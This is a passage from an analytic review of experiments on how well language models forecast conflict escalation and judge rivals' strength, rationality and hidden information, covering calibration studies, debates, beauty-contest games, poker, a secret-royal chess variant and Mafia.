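Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries, but only 53 of them escalated. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the 120 cases from the most covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models classify countries as violent or peaceful instead of forecasting.

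The main test, however, gave the models only the country's name and the dates. It included nothing about whether violence was already rising, so it is not very surprising that they gave the same answer for a country every month. The test with event counts is fairer, and there both models did worse overall. But they received only three monthly totals, while the regression also had figures on deaths. Both models are now old, so these results may not apply to current ones.

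Yes-or-no answers can't show whether a model is calibrated. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) also collected confidence figures from Llama on 310 similar cases in five countries, this time with a full set of evidence. Deaths escalated in 21% of the cases. They compared forecasts made without reflection with five ways of getting the model to reflect first, and corrected the resulting probabilities using the known outcomes. All six versions then had Brier scores of 0.165 or 0.166, while forecasting 21% for every case would have scored 0.166.

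The corrected forecasts therefore had almost no discrimination. One reflection method told the model to respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty, such as conflicting sources or missing evidence. It raised F1 from 0.278 without reflection to 0.379, but even this left the Brier score unchanged.

### Models against the best human forecasters

Newer systems are much better at forecasting in general. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament,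 for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with predictions superforecasters made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn, which should settle that complaint.

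Good Judgment's other objection concerns the type of question, since some ForecastBench questions are about data series, such as economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that AI systems have their greatest advantage on data series, where they have plenty of past figures to work from. On market questions, superforecasters led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April (higher is better). Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, and those figures are older than the July result. But questions about a rival's plans look more like market questions than questions about data series.

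Even the market scores may show little about a forecaster's own judgment, because forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price and could do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. A government trying to work out a rival's secret plans will often have no market price to rely on.

These successes are also mostly on unconditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and they did significantly worse. Newer systems may have improved, but the weakness matters because beliefs about resolve are often conditional.

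The published rankings don't give calibration separately for questions about adversaries. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens tournament wins to exhibition results and notes that AI systems are still sometimes overconfident. The recent Metaculus Cup questions it gives as examples are about Ethiopian election results and the Pope's travel plans, and an AI system can do very well on these without having to detect deception.

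### What a good forecasting score can hide

Some forecasts score better than they should because of when they were scored. Tetlock and Mellers imagine asking whether China and Japan will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If they don't, a forecaster who said 5% scores better than one who said 30%, even if a junior officer nearly started a clash. Li and colleagues counted an event as a no if it hadn't happened by the time of writing, although the war was still going on.

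Leaked outcomes can also make a model look better at forecasting than it is. Li and colleagues ruled out memorised outcomes, but later news seems to have got into the articles they supplied, possibly because news sites updated them after publication. One answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to use only news from before the first strikes on February 28, but it mentions that Mojtaba Khamenei has become Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to March 3. The answer also cites Iranian missile strikes on American bases, and then gives a 95% chance that Iran will retaliate.

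A modest leak can hide serious overconfidence. Suppose that, without leaked reports, only 60% of the forecasts a model makes with 80% confidence come true. If leaked reports lead it to the right answer in a quarter of cases, 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60% = 70% come true, which halves the measured calibration error. If they do so in half the cases, 80% come true and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

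Developers often test forecasting systems on past events, where leaks are hard to prevent. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting claims, discusses the AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it on 64 questions that hadn't yet resolved, but said this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

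A forecast can be accurate without any leak and still rest on a false belief about motive. Suppose a rival either wants a better bargain or is preparing for war. The chance of an attack this month is 2% if it wants a bargain and only 10% if it is preparing for war, because it isn't ready yet. A model that assigns a 90% probability to the rival wanting a bargain puts the chance of an attack at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If it instead assigns 90% to the rival preparing for war, its forecast rises to 9.2%.

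If the month passes quietly, both models get excellent Brier scores, 0.0008 and 0.0085, and the better score goes to the first model, which misjudged a rival bent on war. The quiet month should hardly change either model's estimate of what the rival wants, since it is only about 9% more likely if the rival wants a bargain than if it wants war. A government that disarmed on the first model's advice could be making a terrible mistake, even though the two forecasts differed by only six percentage points.

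### How many crises a test would need

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking better questions, but they would still need enough cases. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to each of many judgments about rivals, and only 60% of them come true. A standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence needs about 36 independent judgments. If 75% come true instead, the test needs about 530.

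Fifteen analysts took almost seven years to write the Canadian forecasts, which averaged about 168 for each of the nine probabilities. If the forecasts were independent, that would be enough to detect a 20-point gap between a typical stated probability and how often the events happened, but not a five-point gap.

Li and colleagues' 42 questions would probably be enough to detect the larger gap if their errors were independent, but they all concern the same war, and several depend on whether Iran's government would hold together. If the correlation between the errors on any two questions is 0.2, the 42 questions carry as much information as 42 / (1 + 41 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent ones.

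At that rate, detecting a gap of 20 points would take about eight wars, even if the model's forecast was 80% on all 42 questions in each, and detecting a gap of five points would take about 116. Researchers can simulate that many crises, but a simulated government may not behave like a real one. Collecting forecasts on even eight comparable real wars would take years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

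## Experiments on judging a rival's strength and rationality

Wars are too rare to test a model's beliefs about its rivals, but researchers can run many contests between models. They can also design contests in which the correct odds are known in advance. For example, a model facing a copy of itself has a 50% chance of winning. In these experiments, models mostly overestimate their own chances. Several studies also conclude that models overestimate other players' rationality, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

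### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech both models privately estimated their chance of winning. The models wrote their openings at the same time, so each made its first estimate before seeing the other's case. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself.

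| Condition | Average estimate after opening | Average estimate after closing | Debates in which both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

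The paper overstates its case when it says both sides cannot logically claim 75%. The two strong rivals in the bargaining example both said 70% and were calibrated, and the models here gave their last estimate without having seen the opponent's closing speech. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence. Each debate has one winner, so calibrated estimates must average 50% over both sides of all the debates, however much each side knows. The different models were therefore overconfident by an average of 23 points after the opening and 33 after the closing.

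This argument doesn't depend on who won the debates, and the study has no reliable record of that. Different AI judges disagreed about the same debate, a judge could reverse its own verdict on a second reading, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. Without reliable verdicts, nobody can compute a meaningful Brier score or check whether models with a stated confidence of 80% won more often than those at 65%.

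Telling the models the answer helped, but less than the 50.0% average suggests. In that condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening estimates averaged 36% and GPT-4o mini's averaged 57%. Only o3-mini gave 50% every time.

Prasad and Nguyen also told models that they faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy of the same model. The models' average opening estimate of their chance of winning was 63.9%, practically the same as when the prompt described the opponent as an equal, although a stronger rival should have lowered it. The estimate rose less over the debate, by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. Asking models to consider how the opponent could win cut the rise further, to 3 points, but they still ended at 70%.

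Overconfidence of this size would rule out most peaceful bargains. If each side thinks it has a 73% chance of winning, both can accept a deal only if war would destroy at least 46% of the prize.

The ten models are now several generations old. The study found no link between a model's overconfidence and its size or benchmark performance, and reasoning models did no better than ordinary chat models. But with only ten models, a correlation would have had to be above about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The study also didn't measure the models' calibration on factual questions, so it can't show directly whether calibration transfers.

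A likely cause of the overconfidence is that models overrate their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models' stated confidence in answers to maths problems was on average 10 points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own rather than the user's. The gap was 30 points for the smaller of two Llama models and less than one point for the larger of two Qwen models, so the debate result may not hold for current models.

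People are overconfident in contests too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied far more than the models', with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. Prasad and Nguyen take this as a sign that people adjust more to the situation, though some of the variation may be noise.

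*Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, reports the human experiment that most closely resembles a crisis. People in a simulated conflict expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

### Predicting one's own success

A model can overrate its chance of winning because it overrates itself, underrates its rival, or does both. Suppose two models attempt the same task. If only one succeeds, it wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides the winner. If the first succeeds with probability a and the second with probability b, the first wins with probability 0.5 + (a − b)/2.

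Suppose a model and its rival each succeed 60% of the time, so the model's true chance of winning is 50%. If the model rates itself at 80% and its rival correctly at 60%, it will estimate its chance of winning at 60%. If it also underrates the rival at 40%, the estimate rises to 70%. If it overrates both at 80%, the errors cancel and the estimate is 50%.

There is good evidence that models overrate their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve. More capable models were generally no better at predicting their own success, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where overconfidence fell with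 each step up in capability.

A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in turn, each of which paid $1 for solving a task and cost $1 for failing. They chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and made about zero profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. However, it mostly became more cautious and didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve.

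Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but the results were poor because those probabilities were too high. A model like this might recommend a disastrous war because it overestimated the chance of winning, even if its decision was sensible given that estimate.

In the third experiment, the models worked on multi-step software problems and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, like the debaters over three rounds. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

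### Checking estimates of another system

None of these experiments measures how accurately a model judges another system's capability. The debate study comes closest, but its models estimate the chance of winning, which mixes the two judgments, and its verdicts are too unreliable to use for scoring those estimates.

Researchers could get better answers from tournaments between models. In the poker matches of *Game Arena* (2026), GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each of nine other models. Researchers could ask GPT-5.2 beforehand to estimate its chances against each opponent, then score those estimates against its win rates.

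The same results show that a general sense of a rival's strength wouldn't be enough to predict how a particular pairing would go. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but came out ahead in only three of its nine pairings. GPT-5 mini lost to most models, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Such a test would also need many matches. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which players can't see the whole board, GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches. That record is compatible with a true win rate from 59% to 100%, so we couldn't use it to judge whether an estimate of 65% or 95% was better calibrated.

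### Guessing how far an opponent reasons

Economists use a game to measure how much reasoning a player expects from others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a given fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best choice is 22, and further steps of the same reasoning lower it to 15 and eventually to 0. A low guess suggests that the player expects the others to reason through many steps.

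*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 16 versions of the game that other researchers had already run with people. Each model played each version 50 times, with a description of its opponents. The table shows average guesses in four versions with 18 players. The winning number is the given fraction of the people's average guess.

| Opponents | Fraction | People | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
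|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models mostly guessed lower than the people had, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. This doesn't mean the models were wrong, because the people guessed too high to win. Over the four versions, Claude's average guess was about 3 points from the winning number, those of Gemini and the two GPT models were 5 or 6 points away, and the people's was more than 10 points away. Only Llama overrated its opponents in all four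 versions, and GPT-4o underrated them in three.

I would not rely heavily on these guesses as measures of belief. The prompt described each model as having the same skills and education as its opponents, so a model may have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. The original experiments are also famous, so descriptions of them were probably in the models' training data.

A two-player version raises further doubt. When two people play for two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a safe choice against any opponent. Yet the models changed their guesses to suit the opponent. Their average guesses ranged from 19 to 26 against economics students, and from 1 to 20 against people at conferences on decision-making.

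Results from other studies conflict. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that models reason through at most one step, fewer than people do. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that reasoning models can outperform people. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops among battlefields without seeing each other's plans. A model could lose that game by misjudging its opponents or by planning badly.

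### Describing the opponent

Models respond strongly, and sometimes too strongly, to descriptions of their opponents. When the target was two-thirds of the average guess, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 24.9 on average against people with low scores on a test of careful thinking, and 0.4 against those with high scores. The original experiment also found that careful thinkers choose lower numbers, but 0.4 is the right guess only if they average 0.6, and even the game theory audience averaged 19.

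In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) varied only the opponent's identity and counted the steps of reasoning each of eight models took before choosing a number. The table shows the averages for four of the models, with counts capped at ten. A count of ten usually means the model went straight to the game's equilibrium, 0.

| Model | Human opponent | AI opponent | Expert | Itself |
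|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The figures for human opponents look reasonable. The students in *Strategizing with AI* averaged roughly one step of reasoning, so the best reply takes about two, and these models used only slightly more than that.

The models' assumptions about AI opponents can't all be right. Five of the eight models, including o3, treated another AI as a nearly perfect reasoner. o3 would be overrating Claude 3.7 Sonnet if the two played each other, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet stops after about four steps of reasoning against an AI. If o3 played a copy of itself, the assumption would be self-fulfilling, because both copies would choose 0.

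Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also told models how deeply their opponents would reason. Most models could then work out the best reply, and the mistakes were largely arithmetic. Like the models that took contracts, these models acted fairly sensibly on their beliefs about the situation.

Other evidence suggests that AI players are less rational than many models assume. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used 1,855 games to estimate how reliably models choose the option with the higher payoff. Their measure, λ, is 0 for random choice and rises without limit as play approaches perfection. If one option is worth one point more than the other, a player with a λ of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a player with a λ of 2.5 picks it 92% of the time. The estimates for the models ranged from 0.05 to 1.10, compared with 1.0 to 2.5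 for people in earlier experiments.

These estimates are rough because the method counts early exploration as irrationality, which lowers them, and because they changed a good deal with the wording of the prompt. Even so, a model that expects perfect play from every AI opponent would often be wrong. People seem to make a similar assumption. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people expect more rational play from an AI than from another person.

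### Predicting choices that are not rational

The clearest case of models overrating people's rationality comes from gambling choices, where researchers know what thousands of people picked. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. They defined a perfectly rational player as one who takes the gamble with the higher average payout.

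When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to people's choices.

Reasoning also affected discrimination and calibration differently. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The model became better at identifying the more popular gamble but too certain that everyone would take it. The models are old, and newer ones may have learned to allow for human error.

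Models also assume that people act rationally when inferring what someone wants from their choices. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between GPT-4o's inferences and those of people looking at the same choices. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so a person checking a model's judgment of a rival may well make the same mistake.

### Overrating a rival's rationality in a crisis

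A model that overestimates a rival's rationality may treat the rival's mistakes as deliberate. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is preparing an attack, and then the neighbour's missile units leave their bases. A neighbour preparing an attack would do this 80% of the time. A peaceful neighbour that never made mistakes would do it only 1% of the time, but real armies misread orders and hold badly timed exercises, so the true figure is 10%. A model that assumes no mistakes raises the chance of an attack to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.009), or 90%, which could persuade the government to strike first. Allowing for mistakes gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

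The same assumption can lead a model to underestimate the risk of war. In the bargaining example, with a prize worth 100 and a war that costs each side 10, a rival that knows it has a 50% chance of winning will accept any offer above 40, so a model might advise offering 45. If the rival puts its chance at 73%, as the debating models did, it will refuse anything below 63. Offering 45 would then lead to a war that the model expected any sensible government to avoid.

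Feedback can correct a wrong picture of an opponent. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 simple programs with patterns that a player could learn to exploit. The strongest models won more often than people did and coped with more complex programs. But they saw the opponent's move after every round, while a government in a crisis may have to decide after seeing two or three moves.

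## Experiments on inferring hidden information and an opponent's next move

In rock-paper-scissors, a player sees the opponent's choice as soon as the round ends. In other games, something stays hidden for longer, such as a card, a role or a plan, and the player has to infer it from what the opponent does. This is closer to the problem a government faces with a rival. But in a game, unlike in a real conflict, the software records the hidden fact, so researchers can check every belief a model states about it.

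If researchers also know how the opponent chooses, they can sometimes compute the correct probability. In Kuhn poker, a small version of poker, two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose a model holds the queen, so its opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. After a bet, the chance of a king is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), or 75%. A model that still says 50% is 25 percentage points too low, which researchers can tell from a single hand. If they could only compare the model's answers with the cards, they would need about thirty hands to detect the error reliably. Researchers can't compute the correct probability this way for real governments, which don't reveal how often they bluff.

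### A chess game with a secret royal piece

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had language models play a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to any other piece. Whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. A player can make the first transfer on their fourth turn and another after fifteen more moves, and nothing on the board shows that a transfer has happened. The opponent was a fixed program that did not adapt to the model. On each turn, the model gave its move and listed the squares it considered most likely to hold the opponent's royal piece, assigning a probability to each and the remaining probability to all the other pieces.

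Most of the results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In two batches of games, it captured 62 pieces that it had just given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one was royal. Its Brier score at captures was 0.1445 (lower is better), while giving every surviving enemy piece the same probability would have scored 0.0203. In both batches, the model's score was about seven times the equal-probability score. Joshi also counted high-confidence captures for four other configurations.

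| Configuration | Correct captures | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, longer output allowed | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

The samples are small, and only the first and last rows clearly differ from each other. Eight captures are too few to tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro is well calibrated or badly overconfident.

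Captures are also a selected sample. A piece that the opponent leaves within reach is less likely to be the royal one. While the king is still royal, the ordinary rules of check prevent its capture, so no capture can be correct. Because a correct capture ends the game, a game can contain several wrong captures but only one correct one. These effects explain much of the low success rate but don't justify the high confidence, since the board showed which pieces were within reach and the model could have lowered its estimates for them.

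To avoid this selection, Joshi also scored every square the model named on every turn after transfers became possible. Flash-Lite still did worse than an even spread of probability would have, by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second.

Most captures had little to do with the model's stated beliefs. In 67 of the 91 cases where Flash-Lite had named at least two candidates before making a capture, it took a piece it hadn't named. This is about what one would expect if its captures and beliefs were unrelated. In one game, it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal. A researcher who looked only at the result would have counted this as a success.

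The task may also have been close to impossible. Even a program with access to the game's internal record did not reliably beat an even spread of probability once the rules no longer revealed the answer. The opponent's choice of a new royal piece was fairly predictable, since three guesses based on the visible position included the right one 83% of the time. But the opponent made transfers at nearly random moments, so nobody could tell when to start looking for a new royal piece. The experiment mainly tests whether a model admits that it doesn't know, much like ConfidenceBench's question about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid. Flash-Lite failed that test, but its failure is only weak evidence of how well it could read an opponent that revealed more.

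### Whether the opponent caused the failure

Flash-Lite also had the worst Brier score on ConfidenceBench, so its chess result may only reflect poor calibration in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench and had the highest success rate in the chess game. The two models rank in the same order on factual questions and on inferring an opponent's secret, as they would if rankings carried over, but two models would match like this half the time by chance. In the forecasts of the 2026 war with Iran, however, Flash-Lite tied for the highest overall score.

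Joshi argues that general overconfidence can't explain the chess result, because it would show up everywhere. Instead, 99.3% of the gap between Flash-Lite's and the even spread's Brier scores at captures came from the high-confidence captures.

This argument is weak, because squaring the errors concentrates the gap in a few cases for any model that is sometimes very confident. Suppose a model captured 100 pieces, none of them royal, and had given 15 of them an 80% chance of being royal and the other 85 a 10% chance. An even spread would have given each 7%. The 15 confident errors account for 96% of the gap, even though the model was overconfident about all 100 pieces. Flash-Lite's confidence on ConfidenceBench was mostly either low or very high, and such a model would produce the same pattern on any subject. Joshi's scores for every turn also show that the problem was not confined to captures.

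Joshi also points out that the other configurations show a weaker form of the failure. That suggests the problem isn't unique to Flash-Lite, but it may not be specific to opponents either, since those models may be overconfident about facts too. A better control would have the software mark one enemy piece at random and ask the model to find it. If the model were just as confident on this task, the opponent's secrecy would not be the cause.

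### Learning from what an opponent does

Poker gives a player more evidence to use, because an opponent's bets carry information about their cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's cards in two-player poker. They compared these beliefs with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation, so it had learned little from the betting.

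The model changed its beliefs during a hand, but the changes were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence. The correlation between the model's changes and the correct ones was about 0.06, so one explains less than 1% of the variation in the other. In the Kuhn poker example, a bet should raise the probability of a king from 50% to 75% if the opponent bluffs with a third of its jacks, but only to 53% if it bluffs with nine in ten. A model that always changes its beliefs by the same amount would treat the two bets alike.

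Llama also estimated a 17% chance that the opponent held one of the weakest hands, when the correct figure was 66%. A player who makes this mistake will give in to too many bluffs, as a government would if it took every threat as a sign of strength.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored every decision that three small open models made in five games, about 1.2 million decisions in the main experiment. The games included two kinds of poker, a bluffing dice game and a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, when asked separately, gave probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. Kingston and colleagues compared these with the correct probabilities for an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy, which nobody can exploit.

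The distance between two sets of probabilities is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. If a model says 50–50 when the truth is 75–25, the distance is 0.25. The models' average distances were between 0.25 and 0.29, better than the 0.34 or 0.35 they would have got by spreading probability evenly. But a player who stated the opening odds and never changed them would have done better, with an average distance between 0.17 and 0.23.

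Good calibration about a hidden card in one game was also a poor guide to calibration in other games. In Kuhn poker, all three models were better calibrated than a player who spread probability evenly. But each model was worse calibrated than that player in most of the pairings of game and opponent that Kingston and colleagues could score.

The reference probabilities can penalize a model for accurate beliefs about its opponent. One of the four opponents always bet, so its bets reveal nothing about its hand. Against that opponent, the correct belief in the Kuhn poker example would stay at 50%, but the scoring assumes an equilibrium opponent and would count this as an error. When the researchers gave the models summaries and transcripts of earlier hands, the models' beliefs moved further from the reference probabilities. The extra text may have confused the models, or they may have been learning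 how their actual opponents played.

More capable models may learn more from an opponent's behaviour. *Belief Calibration Under ToM Elicitation* describes a trading game in which GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 estimated how much a partner valued each item. GPT-4o's estimates were furthest from the partner's own figures, while those of o3 and GPT-5 were closer. The stronger models' estimates also tended to improve as the game went on. But the partner was always a copy of the same model, so a model might do well by assuming that its partner thinks as it does. A real rival may have different values and reasons to misstate them.

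### Suspicion in a game of Mafia

In the party game Mafia, a few players secretly form a team and know who their teammates are. The others try to identify them through discussion and then vote to eliminate a suspect. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) had language models play the game and questioned them privately after each public message. They asked the questions in copies of the players' conversations, so neither the questions nor the answers entered the game. The mafia won 84 of 120 games with this questioning and 89 of 120 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

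In 30 games that a DeepSeek model played in Russian, ordinary players made 722 role assessments with at least 80% confidence. Their confidence averaged 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the assessments were correct, a gap of 28 points. The assessments came from only 22 games and were not independent. If any two from the same game had a correlation of 0.2, the 722 would carry about as much information as 98 independent ones, which is still enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap.

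In the first round, 92% of the same model's role guesses were "Unknown". Confident errors became possible only after the discussion gave the players evidence to interpret, some of it from the mafia. Testing a model's beliefs about a rival before it has any evidence could therefore make it look more careful than it would be in a crisis.

The players also overestimated how often others suspected them. They predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other players' answers showed it in only 420 of the cases compared. A government with the same bias might see hostility in a neighbour that was paying it little attention.

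A single answer is an unreliable measure of what these models believe. Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, and 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same point disagreed. Most of the disagreement came from introductions and night actions. Averaging hundreds of assessments reduces this noise, but a government that asks once about one rival gets an answer that could change if it asked again.

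### From beliefs to actions

An accurate belief about an opponent is useful only if the model acts on it. In Mafia, the models mostly acted on their beliefs, and 176 of 204 votes (86%) went to the player the voter had just ranked as most suspicious.

The connection was much weaker in Kingston and colleagues' games. Their models chose one of the best actions given their stated beliefs in 39% to 53% of decisions, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. In the pairings where the model's action usually changed with the situation, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's model beat chance by 19 and 17 percentage points, while the third model, OLMo, was 4 points below it. In 10 of the 38 pairings where an equilibrium player would have varied its action, the model never did.

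A likely reason for the difference is that voting for one's main suspect takes no calculation, while choosing a bet means weighing the pot, the opponent's possible cards and what may happen later in the hand. The wording of the questions may also matter. Kingston and colleagues described an opponent that nobody could exploit when they asked about beliefs, but no particular opponent when they asked for an action. The models may have been answering about two different opponents. If so, the mismatch does not show that they ignored their beliefs.

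Models don't necessarily act on a belief they are given, either. According to Kingston and colleagues, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) tested models that received a ranking of suspects in Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. Their actions matched the top suspect only about 21% of the time. That figure is a lower bound on how much they used the ranking, because a player can use it without choosing the top name.

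*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines what happens inside a model before it acts. The researchers fitted probes to the internal activity of three open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, to predict hidden facts such as an opponent's card or habits. In four of five tasks, the probes predicted these facts more accurately than the models did when asked directly. The exception was guessing a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method to read the activity.

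A probe might make an inference itself instead of detecting one the model had already made. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained formulas as simple as the probes on the raw record of the game. These formulas did nearly as well as the probes only at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. The probes did better on other tasks, so the models had computed something that was not obvious from the record.

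However, these internal beliefs got worse as a game went on. At first, they changed by about the right amount after each new action. By the tenth round of a simple two-action game, the correlation between their changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the changes had become too small. The opponent's first and most recent actions were also easier to recover from the model's activity than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an adversary could exploit this by appearing cooperative at first, acting differently in the middle and cooperating again near the end.

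The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In the two-action games, choosing the best reply to the belief the probe found would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. When the researchers wrote the belief the probe found into the prompt, the model's actions changed considerably, but its payoffs did not reliably improve.

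Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that models offered paid contracts chose fairly sensibly given their own stated chances of success. Those models only had to accept or decline, and they had an explicit estimate to rely on. So a model might use a probability properly when deciding whether to accept an offer, but not when planning several moves. Better calibration would help less with that kind of planning.

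These probes measure accuracy, not calibration, and fitting them requires many examples where the truth is known. A government has too few such examples about its rivals, so it would have to use a probe fitted on games and hope that it also worked on them.

### Better play without better forecasts

A model can improve its play against an opponent without forecasting the opponent accurately. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) shows this with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Each player picks one of two places. The seeker gains a point if they match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is reversed. The opponents were programs, and the researchers knew their exact probabilities of picking each place. Some followed simple patterns, while others learned how the model tended to play or estimated what it was learning about them.

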